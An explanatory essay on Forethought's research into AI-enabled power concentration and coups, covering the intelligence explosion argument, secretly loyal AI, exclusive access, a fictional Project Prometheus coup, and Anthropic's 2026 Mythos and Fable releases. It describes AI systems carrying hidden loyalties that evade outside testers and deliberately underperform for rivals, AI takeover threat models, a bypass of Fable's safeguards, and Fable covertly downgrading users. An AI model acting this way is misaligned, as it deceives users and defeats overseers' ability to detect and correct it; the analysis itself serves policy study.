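# Forethought on AI-enabled power concentration and what its analysis implies for openness

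## The starting point: "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

AI-enabled power concentration is the gathering of political, military or economic power in very few hands with the help of advanced AI. It can happen slowly, as wealth and control shift towards whoever owns the best systems, or abruptly, through an AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize state power illegitimately. Forethought, a privately funded research non-profit in Oxford, studies both as part of a wider programme on how to handle AI systems much more capable than people.

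Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, wrote the paper that set its agenda with the researcher Fin Moorhouse. Davidson, who had earlier written on whether AI could drive explosive economic growth, wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. When Forethought launched, its founders wrote that senior researchers publish freely and that the group has no "party line", so each paper presents the views of the people who wrote it.

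If openness lets many people use strong AI, a small group will find it harder to outmanoeuvre everyone else, and outsiders will have a better chance of holding the powerful to account. But the same tools will also help dangerous people. Proliferation risk is the danger that terrorists, criminals or hostile states obtain a dangerous capability because it spreads. The size of that risk depends partly on what a developer releases. Model access is permission to use a model, usually through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests and cut users off. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, published for anyone to download, run and modify, and the developer cannot take them back.

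### A century in a decade

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring as much technological progress in under ten years as the last hundred years did.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People in the replay think and confer no faster than they really did, and institutions keep their old timetables. The paper gives a real example of such a timetable: the US drug regulator's meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine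 came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice.

The argument compares how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year at most. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two rates. The computing hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally able model each year. That is growth of 2,400% a year, 600 times the human rate.

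While AI contributes little to research, even growth this fast adds little to total research effort. Once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers do, a point called parity, the total grows at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and quite possible within one.

Extra effort buys less than proportionate progress. Easy discoveries go first, so each further step costs more ("fishing out"), and researchers working side by side duplicate one another ("stepping on toes"). The authors borrow a standard equation from growth economics to allow for both:

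growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The paper sets the exponent λ, which captures stepping on toes, at 0.75, and β, which captures fishing out, at 2.4. For technology to advance ten times faster immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace for ten years, effort must then grow 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620 over the decade, or roughly one doubling every year.

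Against that requirement the authors set two guesses about the decade after parity.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort, whole decade | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

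The aggressive case includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, the improved AI improves it further, and so on without new hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would make progress accelerate. Their conclusion does not need it. In the conservative case there is no loop, training runs have stopped growing, and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. Effort still grows ten million-fold where 620-fold would do, and the equation then gives more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. (Later in the paper they put the low end at ten billion-fold, which does not match their own table. The smaller figure is enough.)

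The estimate also leaves room for more pessimistic inputs. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" assumes that doubling effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware, roughly halves the cost of running a model. A result cited in a footnote implies that halving the cost requires quadrupling effective training compute. Under that assumption, the conservative case gives about threefold growth a year, which is still more than a doubling.

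The evidence for early parity dates from early 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They wrote that, by naive extrapolation, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in three to six years.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also relied on a score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. It cautioned that even hard benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, while researchers have to choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. The growth rates for computing power were rough from the start, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for frontier training runs in 2022–2024.

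### Waiting for experiments

Research requires physical work as well as thinking. Drug trials take time however clever the people running them are, and somebody has to build the pilot plant. If AI greatly increases the amount of thinking but not laboratory capacity, the wait for experimental results will increasingly limit progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow things down. They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if drug development stayed slow. In a footnote, they concede that the average is not so simple, since a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Researchers with almost unlimited cognitive effort available could also design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. When they add physical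 inputs to their equation with a weight of 30%, the initial jump in cognitive effort has to be about 3.7 times larger. They round generously and require a 10,000-fold increase over the decade, which their conservative case exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

This works if extra thought can make up for missing equipment at a steady rate. It works much less well if each experiment depends on the one before. In another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, the authors model that situation by letting progress rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten million-fold increase in effort then gives growth of 19.6% a year, about thirteen times the usual 1.5%, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is included again. The case is a little weaker than they state, because effort reaches ten million-fold only at the end of the decade.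 Average growth over the ten years is therefore nearer seven times the normal rate, which gives about seventy years of progress.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" still treats a century of change in a decade as more likely than not. The exact multiple probably matters less for politics than the footnote suggests, because a legislature that needs years to pass a law would also struggle with fifty years of change in ten.

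### Weapons and power grabs

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their list includes space law and the rights of digital minds. The two challenges most relevant to who should have access to AI are highly destructive technologies and power-concentrating mechanisms.

The destructive technologies include engineered pathogens, which could spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and lie dormant. Faster progress would lower the skill and money needed to make them. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also lists drones. It calculates that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and notes that attacking with a drone swarm is currently much cheaper than defending against one. Other dangers on the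 list could only come from states. A much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals, and a country with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, which gives its rivals a reason to strike before the defence is ready.

Openness matters mainly for the pathogens and the drones, because the barrier there is know-how that a capable model might supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people reckless enough to make a credible threat with a pathogen could extort concessions from everyone else without using it, so the spread of weapons can itself shift power towards the worst actors.

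Power can also concentrate from the top. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and civil service that obeyed one leader would end that dependence. Enemies, insiders at the companies that build military AI, or a sitting government could take over such a force, and a leading company might build one from scratch. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later examined this danger in detail, focusing on AI that is loyal to leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

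Power can also concentrate more slowly, through the economy. If human labour loses most of its value, income goes to the owners of capital and land, who are already far fewer than wage earners. Small economic leads can also widen. In the paper's toy example, two groups' economies both grow as e^(t²), faster and faster, but one group is a single unit of time ahead. Its economy is 20 times the size of the other's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

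The remedies for the two dangers conflict. Keeping the strongest AI from would-be bioterrorists means keeping it from most other people too, which leaves no one able to match the few who have it. Surveillance raises a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help governments find terrorists and coup plotters, but also to help authoritarian governments find dissenters.

### Why not leave it to later AI?

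One argument for leaving all these problems until later is that people who succeed in building aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that does what people intend, could ask it to solve whatever problems remain, and that if they fail, those problems will hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some issues, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

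"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that the problem of power concentration can't be left for superintelligence to solve. A group could use AI systems of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company before superintelligence exists, and that group would then control the later, stronger systems. According to the paper, this danger will probably arrive before the danger of AI itself taking over, because a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human helpers who already hold some power.

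Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, and could promise now to share. Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree. Similarly, nearly everyone in the United States would presumably oppose letting a tiny group seize the government, but that agreement will weaken as it becomes clearer who is likely to win. The argument about timing seems strong, but the bargains are less certain to work, and "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concedes that making such promises credible is very hard.

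"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" covers most of its proposals against concentration of power briefly. One sentence of the introduction proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. It doesn't say who would pay or how much spreading is enough. Spreading out the hardware would make it harder for one government to control all of it, but would do less against a faction inside whichever country held the largest share.

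MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers could write model specs, the documents that describe how their systems should behave, so that AI refuses to help with extreme power-seeking even when the law allows it. Somebody also has to decide in advance what a system should do when a president's order may conflict with the constitution. Machine-learning researchers could organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines, though they would lose most of that leverage once AI can do their jobs. Governments could remove the procurement and security rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. They also warn that merging all frontier development into a single project, which some people favour as a way to stop companies racing, could increase the risk of power concentration.

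*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says almost nothing about open release. It mentions open-sourced weights once, in a passage on who will have superintelligent assistance. Access might be limited to the leaders of AI companies or to influential groups within one country, extend to a much wider public, or be "fully decentralised, with open-sourced weights". The paper neither recommends nor opposes that last option. It warns that a small group with sole access would be hard to hold accountable, and it favours giving more people access to superintelligent advice "while preventing access to particular dangerous knowledge", such as how to design bioweapons. A developer can try to enforce that exception when it runs the model on its own servers, but once the weights are open, the exception depends on safeguards surviving whatever each downloader does to the model.

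## How a small group could seize power: the report on AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy by freeing a ruler from relying on soldiers and officials. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was well short of that when their report appeared in April 2025, but they thought such AI was likely enough within five or ten years to be worth planning for.

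Coups today depend on other people's cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most side with whoever seems likely to win, and a small force can prevail if the rest stand aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. In a mature democracy, soldiers' expectations protect the government because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution, but robots would have whatever loyalties somebody gave them.

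Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company could also run millions or billions of copies of its AI by 2030. They divide a forecast of the largest company's computing power that year, about 10^23 operations per second, by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI uses computation as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies, and Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an American employee, so together the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has roughly 20 million full-time researchers. The report claims that one company could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now, which looks well supported at the top of the range but doubtful at the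 bottom.

### Open and secret loyalty

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one leader or a small group, above the law or any institution. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect it by default, since armies and ministries will face pressure to use AI that follows the law, but they describe how it could happen. During a standoff with a rival power, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority.

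That scenario doesn't require anyone to be plotting. In a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system usually has less information about the situation than a human officer would and is easier to fool. Davidson said on AXRP that a robot army under the president's sole command would go against the spirit of the US constitution, but that he was not confident the text forbids it.

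A company executive has no such authority over an army and would instead need AI systems with secret loyalties, deliberately made to serve one actor while appearing to serve others. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, but add that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide simple aims, but the deception was crude, and in 2025 it would have been hard to corrupt a prominent system without colleagues noticing. Davidson and colleagues expect this to get easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will be watching and outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, though they accept that detection will also improve.

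### Fewer projects

Both kinds of loyalty become most dangerous once AI runs armies and ministries. Exclusive access, where one person or small group can use AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's, could be dangerous sooner. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow first to fewer AI projects and then to fewer people inside each.

Cost is one reason to expect fewer projects. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the report cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving an extra customer costs little by comparison, and markets with such costs tend toward a natural monopoly. But this is a stronger reason to expect few projects than to expect only one, as Davidson and Hadshar had themselves argued in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI,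 or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can.) If revenues are more than double the cost of training, a second company can enter, split the market and still make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

Governments could override the market and centralize AI development. A US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, and officials who worry about terrorists or rival states getting powerful systems may want all the work done in one secure place.

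The last reason is the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A rival only four months behind could then be three years behind in ability, a gap he likens to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

When the coup report appeared, the work behind that 40% was still unpublished. Forethought's later paper on the question, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, runs a model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. One input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson set its range by asking various people how much more efficient than a brain AI could become, then having others review the guesses. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he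 agreed it was fair to want a much wider one, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would make the extreme cases more likely, but it wouldn't make the 40% more reliable.

The leader also has to keep its head start. The second company can begin its own acceleration four months later, when the leader may be running out of easy improvements. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could prolong its advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A lead of many years seems most plausible to them if a government merges the projects.

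In a footnote, the authors list trends that work against concentration. According to records from the research group Epoch AI, four groups made the most expensive models up to 2020, and more than twenty have made them since. Latecomers can often reproduce a frontier capability cheaply a year or two later, thieves may copy the leaders' models, and growing profits may attract new companies. The authors think these trends are weaker overall than the pressures towards concentration.

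The evidence since then supports neither side strongly. In April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. In December 2026, the same three companies have the strongest public models, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. The leading group has not shrunk, but none of the new developers has joined it. A lag of some months is modest at an ordinary pace of progress but would be enormous during the four months that Davidson describes.

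### Fewer people

Even with three leading companies, only a handful of people might have full use of the best AI. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote, many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. The public got a more restricted version months later. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June.

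Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, so that even most staff can't use the strongest hacking or weapons-design abilities. A chief executive could demand an exemption by arguing that the restrictions slow work, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Employees would find either demand hard to resist. Automation would also remove the main reason to give researchers access. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and once it can do the rest of the research, a few executives could direct the whole effort without human staff.

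Giving everyone the same model wouldn't fully solve this, because a model's performance depends on how much computing power it can use on a question. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition as it used more computing power. The people who divide up a company's chips could get much better advice from the same model than their colleagues do.

Outsiders might not know how large the gap had become. As of April 2025, companies had voluntarily promised to share information about their models' abilities, but no rule required them to publish what their internal models could do.

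### Project Prometheus

A fictional case in the report combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. These singularly loyal systems take the place of colleagues who might have objected to his later orders, and access narrows because far fewer people now work with the best systems.

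Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his obedient workforce does it. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's capabilities are now far beyond theirs. Soon the army is using drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

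Open loyalty makes secret loyalty possible, and exclusive access helps people plan and conceal it. Secret loyalty can also produce exclusive access, because a secretly loyal system could use its full capabilities for the person it serves while deliberately performing worse for everyone else or giving that person's opponents bad advice.

Reeves starts out wanting a moderate amount of power, not control of the country, and then sees an opening for more. Davidson and colleagues think this is the most plausible way for a coup to begin. The part of the story about the army is weaker. Davidson himself told AXRP that an automated military would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. It might be too hard for one person to secretly control all of it.

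### Other routes to power

Someone could also gain control of an automated army without hidden loyalties. The army's robots might openly obey one leader, as in the standoff described earlier. Somebody with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over the army's existing machines, especially if one project's AI designed most of them and gave them the same weaknesses. Or a company that had automated its workforce and built a large industrial base might convert its factories to weapons production when the government tried to break it up. This last route doesn't require the state's army to use AI, but it needs the most advanced technology, because the factories and robots would have to work almost without people.

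AI could also help people seize power by older methods. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, nearly all outside mature democracies. Coups have since become less common, and scholars worry more about elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Such a leader could use AI as cheap labour for surveillance and propaganda, which now require many willing officials. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, a problem already seen in countries that depend on natural resources.

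Davidson thinks company bosses and presidents each have advantages in seizing power. A company has exclusive access to its own models from the start, but it must hide any loyalty it builds into them, and someone with a better test could discover that loyalty years later. A president has to fight for control of AI but can demand loyalty in public and call it the normal chain of command. Davidson told AXRP that an openly loyal robot army could be enough for a president to seize power, even without superhuman strategic advice. He was much less sure that exclusive access could be enough by itself.

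This limits what wider access to AI can achieve. Citizens and legislators with excellent models could work out what a president was doing and plan how to oppose it, but they could not install their own software in the government's robots.

### How likely is it?

Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years, according to the episode description in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. The interview first came out in July 2025 as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The estimate is a judgement, because nobody has yet carried out a coup of the kind he describes and there is no track record to calculate from. A figure based on the history of mature democracies would be much lower. Spread evenly, the risk would be about 0.35% a year, but Davidson expects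 most of it to fall within about four years, possibly with no election in that time.

On AXRP he ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, and above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens. Because so few people work on coups, he thought extra effort there would do more good than extra effort on AI takeover. He said he had not compared coups with terrorism in depth. He reasoned that many people want more power, that some of them will control very strong AI, and that a ruler with an AI workforce might never lose office. By contrast, he said, few people want to kill everyone, and nearly everyone else has reason to stop them. If he is right, a government that limits AI to fewer people to guard against terrorists could be making coups, the larger danger, more likely.

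### Trusting the machines

A would-be ruler would have to trust AI with an army. Filan suggested on AXRP that this might deter a company boss, because an AI system that could hide its loyalty to the boss from everyone else might also be hiding aims of its own. Filan thought even a 5% chance of this should worry someone who already had a comfortable life.

Davidson replied that the ability to deceive isn't evidence of a wish to betray, and that the company might have much better tests than outsiders do. He conceded that a coup would require the company to deploy its AI in the army faster than it otherwise would, and that a boss who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that. But he expects companies to deploy their systems widely anyway, because they won't be worried enough. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of a coup either, since someone trying to seize power needs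 AI that reliably does what they want.

Online discussion of the report raised the possibility that a coup might be the lesser evil, if rule by a human usurper is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover and a coup would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. One answer was that attempting a coup gives misaligned AI its best opportunity. The plotter must let AI seize power on his behalf, and he can't easily have people supervise it, because most people would oppose him. If he ends up truly in charge, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was already unlikely. A sceptic replied that misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as he was useful, so even an apparently successful coup would be little evidence that the AI was aligned. The answer seems right about the attempt, and the sceptic's point strengthens it, because a plotter who overestimates his control could bring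 about both a coup and an AI takeover.

### One project or several?

Project Prometheus starts with the kind of merger that Davidson and Hadshar had argued against in their Forethought note, four months before the coup report. A merger removes the competitors who have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. There might be nobody outside the project who could check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army would have no other supplier. The public would probably get weaker AI, and get it later, because the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

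Davidson and Hadshar concede that merging the American projects would have real benefits. American companies would stop racing one another, which could leave more time for safety work. One project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems to defend, so its model weights would be harder to steal. But China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, and a single large project would attract more determined spies. They think a merger is more likely to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to steal it and would have a stronger motive. They also think the US government could secure several projects if it wanted to.

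Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though they say they are very uncertain. This conclusion partly depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably prefer a single project, because each additional developer adds another chance that someone builds a misaligned system, and a bureaucratic monopoly might slow everything down. In January 2026, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* examined a different design, in which several governments would develop AGI together, but Forethought released most of the series as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue.

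Davidson and Hadshar think that how well a government designs and regulates AI development matters more than the number of projects. A single project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But they worry that such rules might not last. Competing companies have to sell good AI to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as the government insisted, and the project might become powerful enough to ignore the government.

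## Who should have access: Forethought's scheme and the restricted models of 2026

However many companies build the strongest AI, somebody has to decide who may use its most dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues compare the coup risk and proliferation risk of four arrangements for any such ability: no one has it, one actor has it, several trusted actors have it, or everyone has it. Giving an ability to everyone lowers coup risk but raises proliferation risk, and for something like pathogen design that increase may outweigh the benefit.

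Davidson and colleagues most firmly reject giving the ability to only one actor. That would make it harder for terrorists to get. But a president or chief executive with the only superhuman hacking system could use it against the people who would normally investigate them, and those people might not know it existed. Sharing it with a limited number of vetted people would add some risk of leaks, but would also give others the means to notice and resist a plot.

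If no one has the ability, both risks look low. A developer can try to arrange this with guardrails, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask for. But the model still has the ability, and the people who run the company control the guardrails. An executive could obtain a copy without them, or tell an automated research team to make one. One actor would then have the ability without anyone outside the company knowing. The arrangement is safe only if nobody can bypass the guardrails, and Davidson and colleagues think the most serious threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives.

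For abilities too dangerous to publish, Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing access among several trusted actors: the company's board, a large number of its employees, auditors and regulators, members of several political parties in both the executive and the legislature, trusted foreign governments, journalists, civil society groups and academics. These actors should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If a developer won't share an ability with them, they should at least see logs and transcripts of how others use it. The list is only useful if the people on it are independent of one another, so a chief executive who picked all of them could defeat its purpose.

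### Different rules for different abilities

Davidson and colleagues would restrict the ability to design weapons and have several government bodies oversee its use. They argue that no private company should develop powerful AI-designed weapons alone, and that no small group of officials should do so without oversight from other parts of government. They also want the military to use AI from several independent projects, so that secret loyalties in one project's AI can't spread through the whole force. Orders to military AI would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto.

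For hacking, the rule is that defenders get access first. AI companies, governments and the operators of essential infrastructure should use a new ability to strengthen their own systems before it spreads. Wider access becomes less dangerous as they repair their software, because the same attack works on fewer systems. During this head start, several people, with AI assistance, should log and review how defenders use the model. Allowing only defensive use is hard, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The monitoring system also has to withstand hacking by the model itself, even while testers are still finding out how well it can hack.

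Davidson and colleagues would give the strongest AI research systems to another group of users: employees on several teams, auditors, and public evaluation bodies such as AI safety institutes. No team or group of executives should have much better models, or much more computing power to run them, than the others. Here too, legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. A researcher might train a model without guardrails either to measure its dangers or to give the boss private use of it. The company could allow such work and later check the logs against each person's job, or require several people to approve it in advance. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more people's approval and closer review.

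Davidson and colleagues want general intellectual and strategic abilities to be public wherever possible. These include the skills of lawyers, campaign managers, lobbyists and forecasters, which could help one politician enormously but seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe if everyone has them. The main exception is super-persuasion, the ability to change people's minds far more effectively than any human could. Even with wide access, they want rules on use. Government AI should serve the public purpose of the institution that uses it, not a party or an individual, and a company's AI should not help executives escape their board's oversight.

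Somebody would still have to interpret such rules. If AI follows what the rules' writers intended, they could have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on one method, but they recommend putting a very large effort into testing the rules and the models on difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anybody's power depends on how such cases are decided.

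The four sets of rules are also harder to separate in a product than in theory. A general-purpose model may excel at hacking, biology and political advice, and a developer can give each ability its own rule only if it can block one without blocking the rest.

### What developers should disclose

People can't object to unequal access if they don't know about it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose their models' capabilities, how they use their computing power, their model specs and their safeguards. The disclosures about capabilities should include models that only staff can use. Records of computing use could reveal an unexplained project that serves one executive. A model spec shows whose instructions an AI system will follow, and a description of the safeguards helps outsiders judge whether a capability that no one is supposed to be able to use is really blocked.

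The public should get this information where possible. Developers may redact details that would be dangerous to publish, but trusted actors should still see them. Davidson and colleagues go further on model specs, saying people should always be able to read the spec of any model they deal with, so they can check whether it is meant to influence them for somebody else's benefit.

A developer may not know the full capabilities it would have to disclose. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they had for any similar task in training. Finding such a model's limit could be prohibitively expensive. A company could therefore publish honest test results and still understate what its leaders could achieve with most of its chips. Tillman asks whether companies should publish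 information about the training tasks that used the most computing power, which would give outsiders a baseline.

### Mythos and Fable

Davidson and colleagues published their scheme a year before Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability. The comparison between their scheme and the events of 2026 is not Forethought's.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave the model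 to organisations that could repair such flaws, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in credits to use it.

Access then changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries, subject to security requirements |
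| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Neither model is available to any customer |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations, with government approval |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1: security professionals who qualify under a programme with three levels of access |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect risky requests) passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 launched without the hacking safeguards.

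Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer.

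The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though harmless programming requests are also blocked more often.

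The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant ways around those safeguards, and provide computing power for government testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear how these commitments addressed the concern about foreign nationals.

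### How well did this fit "defenders first"?

The early steps fit the rule well. Anthropic gave Mythos to people who maintain important software, and they used the time to look for flaws. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious or critical ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The next group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The public then got most of the model's other abilities through Fable, without the dangerous ones. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, which is to give hacking abilities to defenders and abilities for general intellectual work to everybody.

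The monitoring was narrower than Forethought recommends. Anthropic began keeping each record of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. But it said this was for its own safety work and did not offer the logs to independent reviewers.

The partners were also a much narrower group than the trusted actors on Davidson and colleagues' list. Anthropic chose organisations for the software they maintain. That makes sense for repairing flaws, but maintaining software doesn't make an organisation good at checking the power of Anthropic or the president. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so from April until Fable's release in June, opposition politicians and journalists also lacked its help in analysing strategy or the law. Fable reduced that gap and let outsiders test Anthropic's safeguards, as Amazon did within three days.

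Fable's launch was less transparent. At first, when its classifiers flagged a request as suspected distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers, Anthropic passed the request to the weaker model without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days of the launch. Its own disclosure rules had failed users, and people outside the company noticed the problem.

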